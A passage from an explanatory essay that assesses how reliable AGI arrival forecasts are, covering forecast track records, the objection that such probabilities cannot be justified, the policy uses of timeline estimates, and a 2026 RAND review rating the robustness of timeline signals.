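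The existing evidence varies by subject. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner suggested a limit of roughly five years for geopolitical forecasts, while Moore's law predicted progress in chips well for nearly 50 years. A 2013 study found that extrapolation works for technologies more generally, but the authors knew of no evidence that this applies to AI.

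The difficulty of a forecast also depends on the type of question. The paper contrasts asking whether the United States will still be a nation in ten years with asking whether a particular politician will be its president. The first is easier because nations rarely disappear. Similarly, AI forecasters can make long-range forecasts of steadily changing quantities, such as computing power, more confidently than forecasts of single events. Their models then use the forecasts of quantities to predict events, and this conversion has no track record.

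Sarma and colleagues report an analysis of limited data that found forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. This looks like a bias, and people often take it as a sign that the forecasts are worthless.

Forecasts that keep putting AGI about 20 years away aren't necessarily mistaken. Someone who believes that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year should give a median of about 20 years, however many years have passed. They would be mistaken only if the failures or the progress should have changed the 3.4%. The stronger criticism is that forecasters whose estimate never moves can't have learned much from either. In AI Impacts surveys, the median wait has fallen since 2016, so recent forecasters have at least been responding to something.

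### Whether anything can justify the probabilities

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection. They argued that any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction would have to come from base rates, theory or judgement, and that none of the three can support one. The objection is also serious for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a priori models use the same three sources.

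This objection is weaker against base rates for AGI than for extinction. Humanity has never gone extinct, but researchers have tried to build many ambitious technologies, and some of them succeeded. These cases are a poor match for AGI, and Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 under his yearly rule. That range is too wide for many decisions, but a forecaster who accepted it would still need other evidence to justify a forecast of 50%.

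Theory can justify a probability when it describes the process well. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand orbits and can measure the asteroid's own. AI forecasters have a comparable basis for part of their problem, since they can measure growth in computation and have rough scaling laws. But they have no tested theory of how much computation AGI requires, so the objection seems right on this point, and collecting more data on chips won't resolve it.

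We can trust people's judgement on a subject without having a theory of it. Nobody has a good theory of elections or wars, yet some people's probabilities for them have been well calibrated over hundreds of questions. It is difficult to extend that trust to forecasts of AGI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions wasn't associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

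Defenders of the forecasts can reply that decisions need probabilities whether or not anyone can justify them. A government that spends nothing on preparing for AGI is acting as if AGI is too unlikely to be worth preparing for. It makes that judgement even if it refuses to give a number, and the refusal makes the judgement harder for others to criticise.

This reply works for some decisions but not others. Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular schedule. Hiring people who can evaluate AI systems is useful on any schedule, so a government can justify it without a date for AGI. But a government considering strict safety rules that assume AGI is close has to ask how likely that is.

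Another reply is that a number can be useful without being a measurement. If two people say that AGI is "quite likely soon", they may not notice that one means 20% by 2030 and the other 80%. Stating the figures shows that they disagree, and a model can show which input they disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't apply to this use, only to giving a policymaker an 8% chance of AGI as if it were as well supported as an 8% chance of rain.

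### Whether work since 2020 has changed the picture

The panel's feasibility ratings were a kind of forecast, and some have held up well. The experts gave 4.15 to collecting data on human performance that is easy to compare with machine performance, and METR later collected such data for its time horizons. They gave 3.89 to finding useful indicators, and Epoch AI now tracks computation, hardware and costs. Forecasters also have far more models to choose from than in 2020.

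The harder question, which of these models is best, is still open. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rated how robust various signals about AI timelines are:

| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Growth in computation | High |
| Capital investment | High |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium |
| Specific timeline predictions | Low |
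| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

They attribute the low rating of specific dates to the lack of a track record and high sensitivity to the inputs. Both were already problems in 2020. The high ratings are mostly for the models' inputs and the low ones are for their outputs, much as in the Delphi study.

The RAND ratings reflect a small team's judgement of how consistent and independent each signal is, not of how feasible it would be to build a better model, so they don't replicate that study. The review isn't systematic, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The high rating for the movement towards earlier dates is also questionable, because surveys, prediction markets and models influence each other.

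The review also cites a critic of Cotra's report who pointed out that its calculations might not much change the views of readers who start with different beliefs about the key parameters. This problem can affect even a clear, careful and widely read model.

Besides outside replication, Sarma and colleagues propose that researchers build rival models with different structures and publish a comparison of the models' assumptions. This would make it easier to find errors and to see why the models forecast different dates. It wouldn't supply the missing outcomes, and they concede that if the shortest timelines are right, most of this work would come too late to matter.
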